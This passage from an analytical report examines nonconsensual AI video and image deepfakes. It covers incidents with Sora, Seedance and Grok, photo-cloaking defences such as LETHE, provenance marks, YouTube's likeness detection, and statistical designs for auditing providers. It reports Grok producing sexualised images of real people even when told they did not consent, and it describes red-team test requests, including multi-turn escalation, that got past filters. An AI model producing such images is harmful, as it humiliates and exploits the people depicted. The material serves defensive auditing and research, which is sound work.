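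Two of those agencies, Creative Artists Agency and United Talent Agency, had opted their clients out of Sora earlier in the month. United Talent called the app "exploitation, not innovation". The agencies' clients wouldn't have needed to opt out if the opt-in rule had worked.

### A voice from a photo in Seedance 2.0

China's deep-synthesis regulations required ByteDance to prompt users for separate consent. Its Jimeng app nevertheless accepted photos of real people as references when the video model Seedance 2.0 entered open testing in China in February 2026.

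ByteDance's video model recreated Pan Tianhong's voice and office from a single photo of him, and also showed him from behind, according to Sixth Tone's *Viral Deepfake Demo Prompts ByteDance to Limit New AI Video Tool*. Pan posted a video about the results, which he called "terrifying". The model may have guessed what he looked like from behind, but it could hardly have guessed his voice.

Jimeng's operators suspended real-person references the same day. They called this an urgent change "based on user feedback" to keep the creative environment healthy, and didn't explain where the voice had come from. Sixth Tone reported that by the official launch on Thursday, the system blocked uploads of celebrity faces and made users verify their identity before generating content of themselves.

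Pan was animating his own photo, so his test would have passed any consent rule about the photo. But he had agreed only to the use of his face, not his voice. TechNode explains that Seedance generates picture and sound together, in two linked branches of one model. Such a system will give a silent portrait a voice even if the user didn't ask for one.

ByteDance's correction was fast but very broad, because it also stopped people from animating themselves until they had verified their identity. A narrower fix was to use a stock voice whenever the user supplies only a photo, a limit Google adopted for the photo avatars in Vids nine months later. But ByteDance could hardly have built that in a day, and switching off the feature was the safer choice in the meantime.

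### Five causes

A stricter content filter would have dealt with only one of the causes behind these incidents.

| Cause | Where it occurred | What would have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | Sora and the dead | A decision before launch on who speaks for them |
| A rule without a working control | Cranston in Sora; Grok.com in June 2026 | Better filters, and regular checks of published clips |
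| A control on one entry point only | Grok in January 2026; the spicy setting, which xAI withheld from uploads but not from generated pictures | One shared check behind every button |
| An unsafe default | The spicy setting; the voice in Seedance | No nudity and no real person's voice unless the system has a reason to allow it |
| People the consent scheme left out | King, who couldn't record a cameo or decline to | Refusal by default for anyone who can't take part |

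Several incidents appear in more than one row, and fixing one cause can leave the other in place. For example, if xAI had extended the spicy setting's restriction on uploads to generated pictures, both entry points would have had the same restriction, but the setting would still have added unrequested nudity wherever it remained available.

X's defence that users deliberately got around the safeguards fits only the second row, where a rule and a control both exist and someone defeats them. It may well be true of many users in January. It can't explain the Swift clips, because Weatherbed used an ordinary menu as xAI had designed it. It also doesn't apply when the company has put the safeguard on a different button from the one a user presses, because that user has nothing to get around.

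How quickly the companies acted depended largely on whether they were willing to switch something off. ByteDance stopped accepting real people's photos on the day of Pan's video, and OpenAI stopped depictions of King while it worked on its rules. xAI kept image editing running while it adjusted the filters, and its first technical block took eleven days. OpenAI's decision was easier because it concerned only one man, while suspending image editing would have annoyed millions of Grok users. But those users would have lost a convenience for a couple of weeks, which has to be weighed against perhaps three million sexualised images, made when xAI had no way to tell whether the people in them had agreed.

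Outsiders brought all these failures to public attention, and most of them had an audience. Weatherbed and WIRED could publish their findings, Bernice King and Pan Tianhong had large followings, and Cranston had a union. The women whose photos were edited with Grok to undress them could see the results because they appeared in public threads. If someone animates the nurse's staff photo to make her stagger round a ward and sends the clip to a private group chat, no reporter will find it by searching public links. The known cases are therefore skewed heavily towards sexual content and famous people, and we can't tell from them how often systems animate ordinary people in ordinary-looking clips they would have refused.

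## Protection that does not depend on the provider's refusal

xAI, OpenAI and ByteDance could each switch off a feature that was harming people, but nobody can do that for an open-weight model running on the former boyfriend's own computer.

*Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) reports that a few open-weight models have become the dominant tools for making photorealistic intimate videos of people without their consent. It argues that developers foreseeably contribute to the harm when they release capable models without cleaning the training data or adding safeguards, and that download sites make it worse when they don't moderate models built for this purpose. It is fair to demand these measures, but they help only with content that a developer can rule out for everyone. Developers won't remove dancing from the training data to protect the classmate, and a model's weights don't show whether she agreed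 to the video.

Resellers create a similar gap for models that stay on company computers. If CapCut blocks a photo, the requester can look for a more lenient seller of the same Seedance model. ByteDance narrows this gap when it runs the liveness check itself, because a reseller then can't skip it.

Other protections act on the photo before anyone uploads it, on the finished file, or on the site where somebody posts it.

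### Altering a photo before posting it

Image models can react strongly to changes that people barely notice. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026), a survey of the field, explains that almost any picture can be altered in this way. The nurse could protect herself by adding such a change to her photo before posting it, so that a video model animates it badly.

LETHE, a method that Li, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *LETHE*, published in October, targets the way a video model copies someone's appearance from the photo into later frames. In most current models, the copying works roughly like this:

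1. The model divides the photo into patches. For each patch i it computes a key, which encodes what the patch shows, and a value vᵢ, which carries the appearance to be copied.
2. For each patch m of a later frame, it computes a query and compares it with all the keys. The query for a patch of face matches the keys from the face in the photo.
3. The comparison produces weights αₘᵢ that are never negative and add up to one. The new patch receives the weighted average oₘ = Σᵢ αₘᵢvᵢ.

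LETHE alters the photo so that the values become nearly identical. Every weighted average of them is then nearly identical too, so the patches for the nurse's face receive nearly the same information as the patches for the wall behind her.

More precisely, if R is the radius of the smallest ball that contains all the values, the variance of oₘ across the later patches is at most R², whatever the weights. Every weighted average lies inside the ball, so its squared distance from the centre is at most R². The variance is the average squared distance from the mean, which can't be greater than the average squared distance from the centre.

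This bound covers a single copying step in a network with many layers, so it doesn't prove that the video will fail. To test whether it would, the researchers shrank the spread of the values directly inside a working model. Shrinking it by 20% caused visible flaws in the face, and at 30% the clip largely collapsed into blocks of colour with no recognisable person. Random changes of the same size did no comparable damage.

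The nurse can't alter a stranger's model, so LETHE must get this effect by changing pixels. Over 100 rounds, the software adjusts the photo to reduce two quantities. The first, Σ‖vᵢ − v̄‖² / Σ‖vᵢ‖² (where v̄ is the average value), measures how much of the copied information differs from patch to patch. The other falls as later frames draw more heavily on the photo's patches, which makes it harder for the model to compensate with information from elsewhere. No colour value may change by more than 16 on a scale from 0 to 255.

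#### How well LETHE works

Li, Xing and colleagues tested LETHE on 350 close-up portraits from the CelebV-Text collection and 350 pictures of people in action from Kinetics-700. They used the same model to alter each photo and then to animate it. The table shows how closely the face in the clip matched the face in the original photo, according to face-matching software, with 1 as a perfect match.

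| Photos and model | Unprotected | Best earlier method | LETHE |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CelebV-Text, Wan2.1 | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| CelebV-Text, CogVideoX | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Kinetics-700, Wan2.1 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Kinetics-700, CogVideoX | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.25 |

The best earlier method in all four rows was Anti-Prompt, also from 2026. LETHE's lead over it looks modest in these rows but is much larger for picture quality. On the portraits with Wan2.1, the quality score for individual frames fell from 0.91 to 0.40 with LETHE and only to 0.84 with Anti-Prompt. This matters because a good-looking clip of someone slightly unlike the nurse could still fool colleagues who recognise her uniform and ward, while a badly smeared clip is much less likely to.

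Photos often lose detail when people share them, and an attacker can try to remove the protection. LETHE remained effective after JPEG compression, added noise, blurring and colour reduction. Two programs designed to remove protective changes raised the similarity score from 0.43 to about 0.56, roughly a third of the way back to the unprotected level.

The protection also carried over to models that the researchers hadn't used to create it. On two models with the same architecture as Wan2.1, it lowered all the scores by about 40%. On two quite different ones, it lowered face similarity by about 30%. All of these models are open, so the results don't show what would happen in Gemini or Grok.

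*IPV-Bench* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) independently tested five older methods on four video models, allowing each method the same maximum change to each pixel. It first measured how much two random samples of unprotected clips differ by chance. Only 4 of the 20 combinations of method and model produced a larger difference, and none did on ByteDance's commercial Seedance. Plain random noise produced a larger difference on two models. The benchmark doesn't measure whether the person is still recognisable, so it could miss a method that changes the face but leaves the video smooth. Even so, the results give reason for caution, and LETHE needs a similar independent test on commercial systems.

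The same study found that the changes are more visible on smooth surfaces such as faces than in busy pictures, which is a drawback for staff portraits because they are mostly face.

#### Allowing some animations

LETHE is meant to spoil every animation of a photo, including one that the nurse's sister makes for her birthday. *HARU* (Yajima, Chang and colleagues, 2026) is meant to spoil only harmful ones, by targeting the model's response to a list of harmful concepts. Across two models, it cut the rate of harmful videos by 30 percentage points, while the models' success in following harmless instructions fell by only 2.8 points.

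LETHE in effect bans animating the photo, while HARU limits what the animation can show. HARU therefore has the usual weakness of content limits, since a dance wouldn't normally be listed as a harmful concept. For a private person who hasn't agreed to anything, I think LETHE is the better default, provided she keeps an unaltered copy for her family.

#### Later models

The nurse's protected photo stays as it was on the day she posted it, while video models keep changing. An attacker can save the photo and wait for a model that the protection doesn't affect, or he may be able to modify a current one. *Beyond User-Side Defenses* (2026) points out that these protection methods assume a fixed model, and cites an attack that neutralises existing ones by adding small trained components to the model. Only someone who controls the weights can do this, so the protection is least dependable with open-weight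 models, where she has no provider to rely on.

A protective change computed in 2026 may not work in 2029. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* notes that a decade of new designs hasn't removed image models' vulnerability to such changes, so somebody could probably compute a new one then, but the old one could still fail. Li, Xing and colleagues suggest that LETHE transfers because all the models they tested combine information from the photo through the same kind of weighted average. If they are right, it may last as long as that design does. They present this as a hypothesis, which is not enough to justify posting a risky photo.

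Developers could help protect photos by building a weakness into their models. *Beyond User-Side Defenses* describes GuardDoor, which retrains part of an image model so that it turns any protected photo into a fixed pattern. This requires the developer's cooperation, though, and anyone with the model's weights can try to remove the change through further training.

All this is a lot of work for the depicted person. She has to alter every photo before it goes online, and LETHE needs a large video model to compute the change; the two in the main tests have 5 billion and 14 billion parameters. Most people couldn't run such a model at home, so she would probably have to send the unprotected photo to a service. She also can't alter the photos her friends post, and the hospital put up her staff photo years ago. As *BlurGuard* (2025) acknowledges, one unprotected copy of an image in public defeats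 the protection. It would make more sense for phones and photo-sharing sites to offer the alteration as a setting, and for employers to use it on staff pages.

### Marks that show where a clip came from

Provenance marks can help people trace a clip after it is made, but they can't stop anyone from making it. For Sora, OpenAI embedded signed metadata under the C2PA industry standard, added invisible signals, put a moving watermark with the creator's name on many clips, and kept internal search tools that could match a picture or sound to Sora's output.

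| Mark | What it can show | What can remove it | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| C2PA metadata | Which system signed the file, and whether anyone has changed it since | Re-encoding or screen recording, unless the software copies the metadata | Anyone with suitable software |
| Invisible watermark | That a particular company's model made or edited the clip | Heavy editing, though ordinary compression usually leaves it readable | Anyone to whom the company gives a detector |
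| Visible watermark | That the clip came from an AI system | Cropping, blurring or painting over it | Anyone who looks |
| Internal search | That the provider's own system made the clip | Heavy editing, or deletion of the provider's records | Only the provider |

Metadata is the most informative of these marks, but it is the easiest to lose because it is stored alongside the picture rather than in it. A missing mark proves very little, since the clip could be genuine footage, could have lost its metadata in a messaging app, or could come from an open-weight model whose user switched the marking off.

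Marks also work only if somebody checks them. PetaPixel's *Google’s New Gemini Omni AI Video Model Can Do Crazy Things* reports that a reporter at The Verge used Omni to make a fake video that convinced her husband. The clip would have contained Google's invisible watermark, SynthID, and he could have checked for it in Gemini, Chrome or Google Search, but people don't check a video of their wife for a watermark. PetaPixel also asks what happens to viewers who don't use Google's products.

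A mark that survives in the clip is useful to the nurse mainly because it shows her which company to complain to, and that company may be able to find the account responsible. To read the mark, she needs a copy of the file and may have to try several companies' detectors. Internal search would suit her better because it doesn't require an intact mark, but she has to persuade the provider to run it, and the provider has to still be in business. If OpenAI's deletion of Sora data includes the search records, nobody can trace an exported clip that way any more.

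Viewers can learn from a label that she didn't stagger round the ward, but the label doesn't replace her permission, and her colleagues can laugh at the clip just as easily. Google states that an AI label does "not allow you to use someone's likeness without permission", Rijo (2026) reports in *Likeness detection*. But according to Digital Watch's *YouTube expands AI likeness detection tool to more creators*, whether a clip is labelled is one of the factors YouTube considers when somebody asks it to remove the clip. That makes sense for a satirical clip of the minister, where the main danger is that people believe it, but a label shouldn't count for much when the complaint is humiliation.

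### Searching for a face on sharing sites

Likeness detection compares the faces in newly posted videos with those of people who have asked a site to look for them. YouTube runs the best-known system, which it developed with the talent agency CAA. People enroll their faces voluntarily, as they could in a register kept by a video provider, but the system searches for clips only after they are posted and doesn't prevent anyone from making them.

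To join, a person must be over 18 and own or manage a YouTube channel. She must also agree to biometric matching, supply a government ID and record a short video of her face. Verification can take five days. YouTube then makes a face template from the recording and her uploads, and keeps it for up to three years after she last signs in, unless she leaves the scheme sooner.

YouTube scans each new upload once and puts possible matches in a list for her to review. The list can include genuine footage of her, because the system doesn't reliably separate it from fakes. For each video she can request removal on privacy grounds, make a copyright claim if it reuses her own footage, or archive the match and leave the video up.

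When YouTube reviews a removal request, it considers whether the clip is realistic, whether viewers can identify the person in it, and whether it is parody or satire. Under YouTube's privacy rules, the uploader first gets a chance to trim the video or blur part of it. Since August 2026, a match can also lead to a likeness claim, which can block the video completely. The uploader can dispute the claim on the grounds that the person consented, that the video is satire or in the public interest, that AI didn't make or alter it, or that the person isn't in it.

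The satire ground matters because YouTube has offered the tool to some politicians since March. The minister could use it to find the clip of her auctioning off the parliament building and have it blocked. The uploader should win the dispute, but if the review takes two weeks, the clip will no longer be topical. Rijo (2026) notes in *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos* that YouTube's announcement gave no timetable for reviewing disputes and no figures on how many succeed.

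#### Who benefits so far

There is little public evidence of how well the tool works. When YouTube extended it to politicians and journalists in March, the company didn't disclose how many people were in the group or which countries it covered, according to Rijo. eWeek's *YouTube Expands AI Likeness Detection to Celebrities* points out that a match doesn't automatically lead to a takedown. A count of matches therefore wouldn't show how many fakes came down. Outsiders would also need figures for enrolments, requests and removals to tell how much the system helps the people who join.

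The system suits famous people best. In April, YouTube opened it to celebrities and their agencies, whether or not they have a channel (*Expanding likeness detection to the entertainment industry*, 2026), but the nurse would have to open one. PPC Land's *YouTube's AI face shield now covers every creator 18 and over* adds that privacy complaints must generally come from the person affected, or from a legal representative or guardian. YouTube won't accept one on behalf of a colleague or employee, so the hospital couldn't complain for her. If the classmate is 16, she can't enrol, although YouTube scans children's faces in uploaded videos while it looks for enrolled adults.

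Voices are only partly covered. In October, *Made on YouTube 2026* (Stout) reported that YouTube would add speaking voices later in the year to make matching more accurate. *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music* (Diab, 2026) reports that on 4 December YouTube began offering artists a tool that finds AI imitations of their singing. Someone whose voice appears over another person's face can still file an ordinary privacy complaint, but has to find the video first.

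The biggest gap for private people is that YouTube doesn't search older videos when someone enrols. A celebrity can enrol as a precaution, but the nurse will probably hear of the tool only after a colleague shows her a fake. Enrolling then won't find that video or any others like it that are already on the site. Searching the whole archive for every new member would be expensive, but YouTube could at least search the older videos that carry an AI label or a SynthID watermark, which would be a much smaller job.

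TikTok was testing a similar tool in July (Priyadarshini, 2026, *After YouTube, TikTok is testing its own AI likeness detection tool*). If each site runs its own register, the nurse will have to submit her face to every one, and none will find a clip that her former boyfriend sends to a group chat elsewhere.

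## Checking compliance at scale

To learn how often a provider breaks its own rules, someone has to measure the rate deliberately instead of waiting for reporters or victims to find failures. Measuring it requires a more precise claim than X Corp.'s statement that it had cut Grok's violations by about half.

### What a compliance claim has to state

A testable compliance claim specifies a rule, a population of requests, an error rate and a date. For example, xAI could claim that, in the first week of December 2026, Grok carried out fewer than 1 in 10,000 requests to undress a real adult in an uploaded photo, whether users made them on X, in the app or on the website.

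A compliance claim is easy to satisfy if it leaves out the rule, the population or the date. Without a stated rule, the company can count only full nudity as a violation and ignore bikinis. It can also test the public account and skip the app if it doesn't state the population. The date matters because providers change their filters without notice.

A compliance claim should also include a false refusal rate. A provider can comply fully with a poor rule, so an auditor should report two results, one measured against the provider's own rule and one against a rule that requires the depicted person's agreement.

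| Method | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Test requests from outside | How often a given kind of request gets through, including in private tools | How often real users make such requests |
| Sampling public output | How much violating material people can see, and whom it depicts | Refusals, and anything users keep private |
| Provider's logs and evaluations | Both error rates across all traffic | Whether a requester's claim of consent was true |
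| Regulators' demands | The provider's internal records, with penalties for withholding them | A quick answer, or anything about services outside the law |

### Reuters' test requests

In January 2026, nine Reuters reporters, six men and three women in the US and the UK, gave Grok fully clothed photos of themselves and one another and asked it to show the people in sexually provocative or humiliating poses. Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) reported that Grok sometimes complied even when the prompt said the person didn't consent. This is a good design because the people in the photos were part of the test, but the prompts still contained the information that should have made Grok refuse.

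The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* reports that Grok produced sexualised images in response to 45 of 55 prompts (82%) between 14 and 16 January. In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporters had warned that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said that the images would be used to degrade the person. On 27 and 28 January, Grok complied with 29 of 43 prompts (67%).

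Reuters couldn't tell whether the lower rate reflected a change to the system or chance. The drop was 14 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −3 to +32, so the data are consistent with anything from a slight deterioration to a large improvement. The reporters would have needed about 140 prompts in each round to detect a drop of this size reliably.

Even that calculation assumes independent prompts, but some of the reporters' requests were follow-ups in the same conversation. One reporter asked Grok to put a shy colleague in a bikini, then asked for a more outrageous pose, and then told Grok that the man was crying. Grok may be more likely to comply with a request after complying with an earlier one, so 55 prompts provide less information than 55 separate tests. The published totals also combine both countries, although X had announced a block that depended on local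 law.

Grok produced no sexualised image of the person in 24 cases across both rounds, but it described the request as inappropriate in only seven of them. In other cases it didn't respond, returned a generic error or showed a different, apparently AI-generated person. A generic error isn't evidence of a safeguard, because the same request may succeed later.

Reuters gave the same or nearly the same prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama, and all three declined every time. These refusals suggest that AI systems can recognise such requests.

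### Sampling public images

AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates algorithms, collected 20,000 images that the @Grok account had made for 8,500 users between 25 December and 1 January. Bouchaud (2026) reported in *Grok Unleashed* that 53% of the images showed people in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis. A small Google model sorted the images, and a manual check of 100 confirmed the proportions, though a sample of that size can confirm a figure near 50% only to within about ten percentage points.

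By 13 and 14 January, the share had fallen below 10%, according to AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026). It's tempting to conclude that X's new filter stopped most of the abuse, and it may have. But a sample of published images contains no refusals, so it can't show the miss rate directly. If p is the share of requests that break the rule, m the share of those that get through, and f the share of allowed requests that the system blocks, then the violating share of published images is

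v = pm / [pm + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

Suppose that half of all requests broke the rule and the system blocked nothing at first, so v was 50%. A filter that caught 89% of the violations would cut v to 10%, if users kept making the same requests and the filter blocked no allowed ones. But v would also fall to 10% without a filter if only one request in ten broke the rule. X had restricted the @Grok account's image tools to paying users on 8 January, so some of the fall may have come from a change in who was asking.

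Reuters began its first round on 14 January and got images from 82% of its prompts. Both results can be right, because AI Forensics measured what people saw on X and Reuters measured what Grok did when someone asked. AI Forensics also found that Grok's own website and app would make much more explicit images, including full nudity, than Grok did on X.

#### The estimate of three million

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, drew a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok had posted on X over eleven days from 29 December. Software classed 12,995 of them, or 65%, as sexualised. The Center applied that share to a total of about 4.6 million images and estimated that 3,002,712 were sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. The sample included 101 sexualised images of likely children, from which the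 Center estimated a total of 23,338.

If the sample was random, the estimate of three million images has a sampling error of only about 30,000. The estimate for children is less certain because it is based on 101 cases, and a fair range would be 19,000 to 28,000.

Errors by the software matter more than chance here. Red Hot Cyber reported that the Center used GPT-4.1-mini, with an F1 score of 95%, and checked the images of children by hand. F1 combines precision P, the share of flagged images that belong in the category, with recall R, the share of images in the category that the software flags:

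F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

The true share is the measured share multiplied by precision and divided by recall. If precision and recall were equal, the errors would cancel out and the true share would be 65%. But an F1 of 95% is consistent with a true share from 59% (perfect recall and 90.5% precision) to 72% (perfect precision and 90.5% recall). The total could therefore be from 2.7 to 3.3 million.

The definition of a sexualised image matters even more. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* explains that the Center counted photorealistic pictures of people in swimwear and didn't look at the prompts. Its total therefore includes edited photos of real people, images of invented people and perhaps some pictures that users requested of themselves. The total is a reasonable measure of how sexualised Grok's output was, but it doesn't show how many people Grok undressed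 without their consent.

Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, describe a separate count by The New York Times. The newspaper used one AI model to find women and another to find sexual content in 525,000 images from the first week of January, and reporters checked a selection by hand. It conservatively estimated that 41% of the images Grok had posted in nine days, or 1.8 million of 4.4 million, sexualised women. Most of the gap between 41% and 65% probably comes from differences in what each team counted.

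#### The Delft study

Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, came closer to measuring violations because they examined each request together with its result. From 19 February to 27 March, they used ten research accounts to visit Grok's public replies at random times and collected about two million conversations. Grok had generated an image in 51,477 of them, and the images were still available for 50,041.

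A vision-language model flagged 2,643 conversations in which a user seemed to have asked for an intimate image of a real person and Grok had complied. A human annotator confirmed 1,526 of these, which is 3.05% of all the conversations checked. In 57 of the confirmed cases, the user claimed to be the person in the picture, and excluding them lowers the share to 2.94%.

The human check removed 42% of the flagged cases, so the software's count alone would have been much too high. The check for missed cases was weaker. Fontana and colleagues tested the model on 200 conversations, only 100 of which it had left unflagged. If one of those 100 was a real case, the same rate across the roughly 47,000 unflagged conversations would add about 470 cases and raise the estimate from 3% to 4%.

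| Study | Dates | Sample | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---:|---|---:|
| Bouchaud | 25 December to 1 January | 20,000 images | People in minimal attire | 53% |
| Conger and colleagues | 1 to 7 January | 525,000 images | Sexualised images of women | 41% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | From 29 December, for eleven days | 20,000 images | Sexualised photorealistic images of anyone | 65% |
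| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February to 27 March | 50,041 conversations | Intimate images of real people that a user had requested | 3% |

The last row shows that Grok was still publicly sexualising people throughout the five weeks, after X had announced its restrictions. The definitions differ too much to conclude that abuse fell from 65% to 3%.

The Delft study also found that a few users caused much of the harm. Of the 839 users involved, 170 had made more than one such request, and they accounted for 56% of the cases. Nine accounts were responsible for a fifth of the cases. X could have prevented those by suspending the accounts, without improving its filter.

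### What the provider's own figures can add

The provider has records that outsiders lack, including every refusal, private clip and account history. It could grade a random sample of requests each week to estimate both error rates for real traffic, separately for each product and country.

The logs are less useful for checking consent. If a requester falsely declared that the nurse had agreed, the log contains the same ticked box as it would for an honest user. A provider that verifies consent keeps a record of a live check, so an auditor can confirm that each clip has one.

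For logs to help, someone also has to read them. Vergnolle cites a press report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

Published evaluations are easier to get than logs, but they often leave out the counts. OpenAI didn't break down its Sora 2 test prompts by category, so its score of 98.40% for blocking sexual clips that used a likeness could mean 123 clips out of 125 or 4,920 out of 5,000. The true miss rate could plausibly be from 0.2% to 5.7% in the first case and from 1.3% to 2.0% in the second. OpenAI could resolve this by adding a column of counts to its results.

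The way a provider counts refusals can also hide failures. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (2026), a case study of a different kind of misuse, found that overall refusal rates can conceal answers that sound like refusals but still contain useful instructions. An image-to-video service could have the same problem if it shows a warning but still delivers the clip. The paper recommends regular independent audits with enough access and large enough samples, and asks providers to disclose which model version is running.

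### What regulators can demand

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to pay for an independent audit every year. Researchers can request public data, and those vetted by a national regulator can also request internal data. A vetted team could ask for a sample of requests that Grok refused, which would provide the figures missing from every public sample.

In practice, access has been difficult. Fontana and colleagues applied to X in late 2025 for public data on Grok, and X declined. Marsh, in *Sexualized images on X*, says X also blocked AlgorithmWatch's research into such images. The EU fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data, according to *EUがXにDSA史上初の制裁金1億2000万ユーロを科した* on 誰が何をしたか覚えていよう, a Japanese site that records such cases. In July 2026, MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA*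 reported that the Commission had accepted X's plan for complying. Fontana and colleagues could test that plan by applying again.

The Commission has become more demanding about risk assessments. Sarah K (2026), in *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, reports that it called Meta's assessment of under-13s on its platforms "incomplete and arbitrary", partly because Meta hadn't properly considered outside evidence. The Commission also faulted the shopping platform Temu for relying on general information about online commerce instead of examining its own service. If it applies the same standard to X, X will have to explain why its own assessment differs from studies like the Delft one.

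The process is slow, though. The European Commission opened proceedings against Meta in April 2024, and its *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced preliminary findings on scam advertisements only on 3 December. Meta can now inspect the file and reply before the Commission decides on a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. OpenAI closed the Sora 2 app less than seven months after launch, so a case on that timetable would have reached preliminary findings after the app was gone.

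In Britain, the Online Safety Act lets Ofcom demand information from companies it regulates, require them to run a test or demonstration, and commission a report from an outside expert. Ofcom (2026) fined one pornography provider £700,000 in September for having no age checks and another £30,000 for ignoring a legally binding information request. If fines for withholding information are usually that much smaller, a company hiding a serious violation might prefer to ignore the request and pay the fine. The maximum penalties are much higher, and Ofcom should be ready to use them when the missing information would decide the case.

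Regular reporting may work better than occasional demands. Ofcom's *Monitoring X’s response to hate and terror content, and Grok investigation latest* (2026) says X has submitted its first quarterly report on how it handles suspected hate and terror content that users flag. A similar report on animated photos could give the number of requests, refusals, complaints and confirmed violations for each product. X would produce these numbers itself, so Ofcom would need to check a sample.

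### How many tests a clean result needs

Suppose an auditor sends n independent requests that the rule forbids, and the system refuses them all. If the true miss rate is r, the chance of this happening is (1 − r)ⁿ. To find the largest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − r)ⁿ = 0.05, so r ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, an auditor who runs 300 tests without a failure can say that the miss rate is probably below 1%. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests, also without a failure.

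| Failures found | Tests needed to show a miss rate below 1 in 10,000 |
|---:|---:|
| 0 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 47,400 |
| 2 | 63,000 |
| 5 | 105,100 |

The small tests described so far fall well short of this. If Reuters sent all 98 of its prompts to each rival, a clean record shows only that each rival's miss rate on such prompts was probably below 3%. A perfect score on the 392 pairs of photo and text that Ma and colleagues assembled would lower that limit to about 0.8%. Both tests are large enough to catch a system that fails often, but too small to show that a system fails very rarely.

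The difference between a miss rate of 0.8% and one of 1 in 10,000 matters at the scale of the largest services. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 of Grok Imagine's 41.5 million daily videos in early 2026 had started as a forbidden request, or 41,500 a day. The first rate would let through 332 of them a day, and the second about four.

The 30,000 tests also have to be independent. An auditor can create 30,000 requests by combining 100 photos with 300 instructions, but if the age classifier misjudges one face, it may do so in all 300 requests that use that photo. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of tests by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the number of tests per photo and ρ is the correlation between results for the same photo. With k = 300 and ρ = 0.01, the 30,000 tests give as much information as about 7,500 independent ones, so finding no failures shows a failure rate below 4 in 10,000.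 Adding photos therefore improves the audit more than adding instructions for the same photos.

Such an audit is affordable. Google charges $0.07 a second for Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, so 30,000 five-second clips would cost $10,500. Recruiting enough people for the photos would probably cost more.

### Designing the audit

xAI has agreed with the Canadian regulator to have yearly outside audits, and the EU's nudification ban expects providers to have safeguards that "demonstrably" work. The following design would give either regulator a usable answer.

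The auditor starts by recruiting adult volunteers of different ages, sexes and skin colours. Men should be included because Grok kept undressing men after it had mostly stopped undressing women. A few volunteers should be well known, to test the prominent-person filter. Each volunteer sees the list of instructions in advance, strikes out any they dislike, and agrees on who may see the clips and when the auditor will delete them.

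#### Matched requests

To test how a system handles consent, the auditor changes who is asking and keeps everything else the same. A volunteer uploads her own photo from her own account and asks to see herself dancing. Another tester uploads the same photo with the same words. Under consent verification, the volunteer should get her clip after a live check and the other tester should get a refusal. Under an attestation rule, the other tester tries once without ticking the consent box, which should fail, and once after ticking it falsely. The second attempt will probably succeed, which shows how much the rule depends on users' honesty.

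An auditor can use synthetic faces to test requests that no volunteer should have to accept, such as a degrading scene, and to check whether filmmakers can use invented characters. But a system may treat generated faces more leniently than real ones, so the auditor should send some ordinary requests with both kinds of face. If the refusal rates differ, results from synthetic faces don't apply to real people.

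Every forbidden request needs a harmless control. If the test request is to show a colleague undressing, the control could be to show the same colleague taking off a raincoat.

#### Products, regions and wording

The audit should cover every way into the system, including the website, the app, the developer interface, resellers and any button inside a social network. Auditors should also use accounts in several countries, since a provider may block an image only where it's illegal.

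Five entry points, three regions and six kinds of request, with each kind tested as a matched pair, make 180 combinations. At 170 tests per combination, the audit needs 30,600 tests. A clean result for one combination shows only that its miss rate is below about 1.8%, but 170 tests are enough to find a missing control. If xAI had forgotten to connect the filter to one button, most of the tests there would fail. The auditor can add tests later where traffic is heaviest.

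Test instructions should go beyond the examples the company has named. After X announced its limit on revealing clothing, Conger and colleagues found that Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits. In the Delft study, 5% of the confirmed cases involved a request for swimwear, while 54% involved some other kind of sexualised outfit or a broader change of clothing that included it. Users also built up results in steps, so some tests should run over several turns of conversation.

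A few test accounts should keep making forbidden requests for several days to see whether the provider ever warns or suspends them. This matters because much of the abuse on X came from repeat users.

#### Grading and repeats

Software can sort the results into five groups: delivered as asked, delivered in altered form, partly delivered, refused, and failed for an unknown reason. The auditor should retry failures later and use refusal codes where the provider supplies them. People should then check every apparent violation and a large random sample of the rest, since even rare misses by the software can distort a low violation rate.

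Reviewers will still disagree about some cases. In the Delft study, three annotators judged the same 200 conversations, and their agreement on whether the user had asked for an intimate image was 0.725, on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. They disagreed about whether some pictures were intimate and whether some showed a real person. An audit can't measure an error rate of 1 in 10,000 against a rule that careful people interpret differently in one case out of ten. The provider would first have to make the rule clearer, perhaps starting with the phrase "false light".

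The auditor should run each request several times because the output is partly random. It could run a smaller set of about 300 requests every week, and the full audit after each new model or major change to the filters. It should publish the counts, dates and model versions, but keep successful prompts private and replace some of them each time. Otherwise the provider could tune its filter to the test, and users could copy the prompts that worked.

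### Obstacles for auditors

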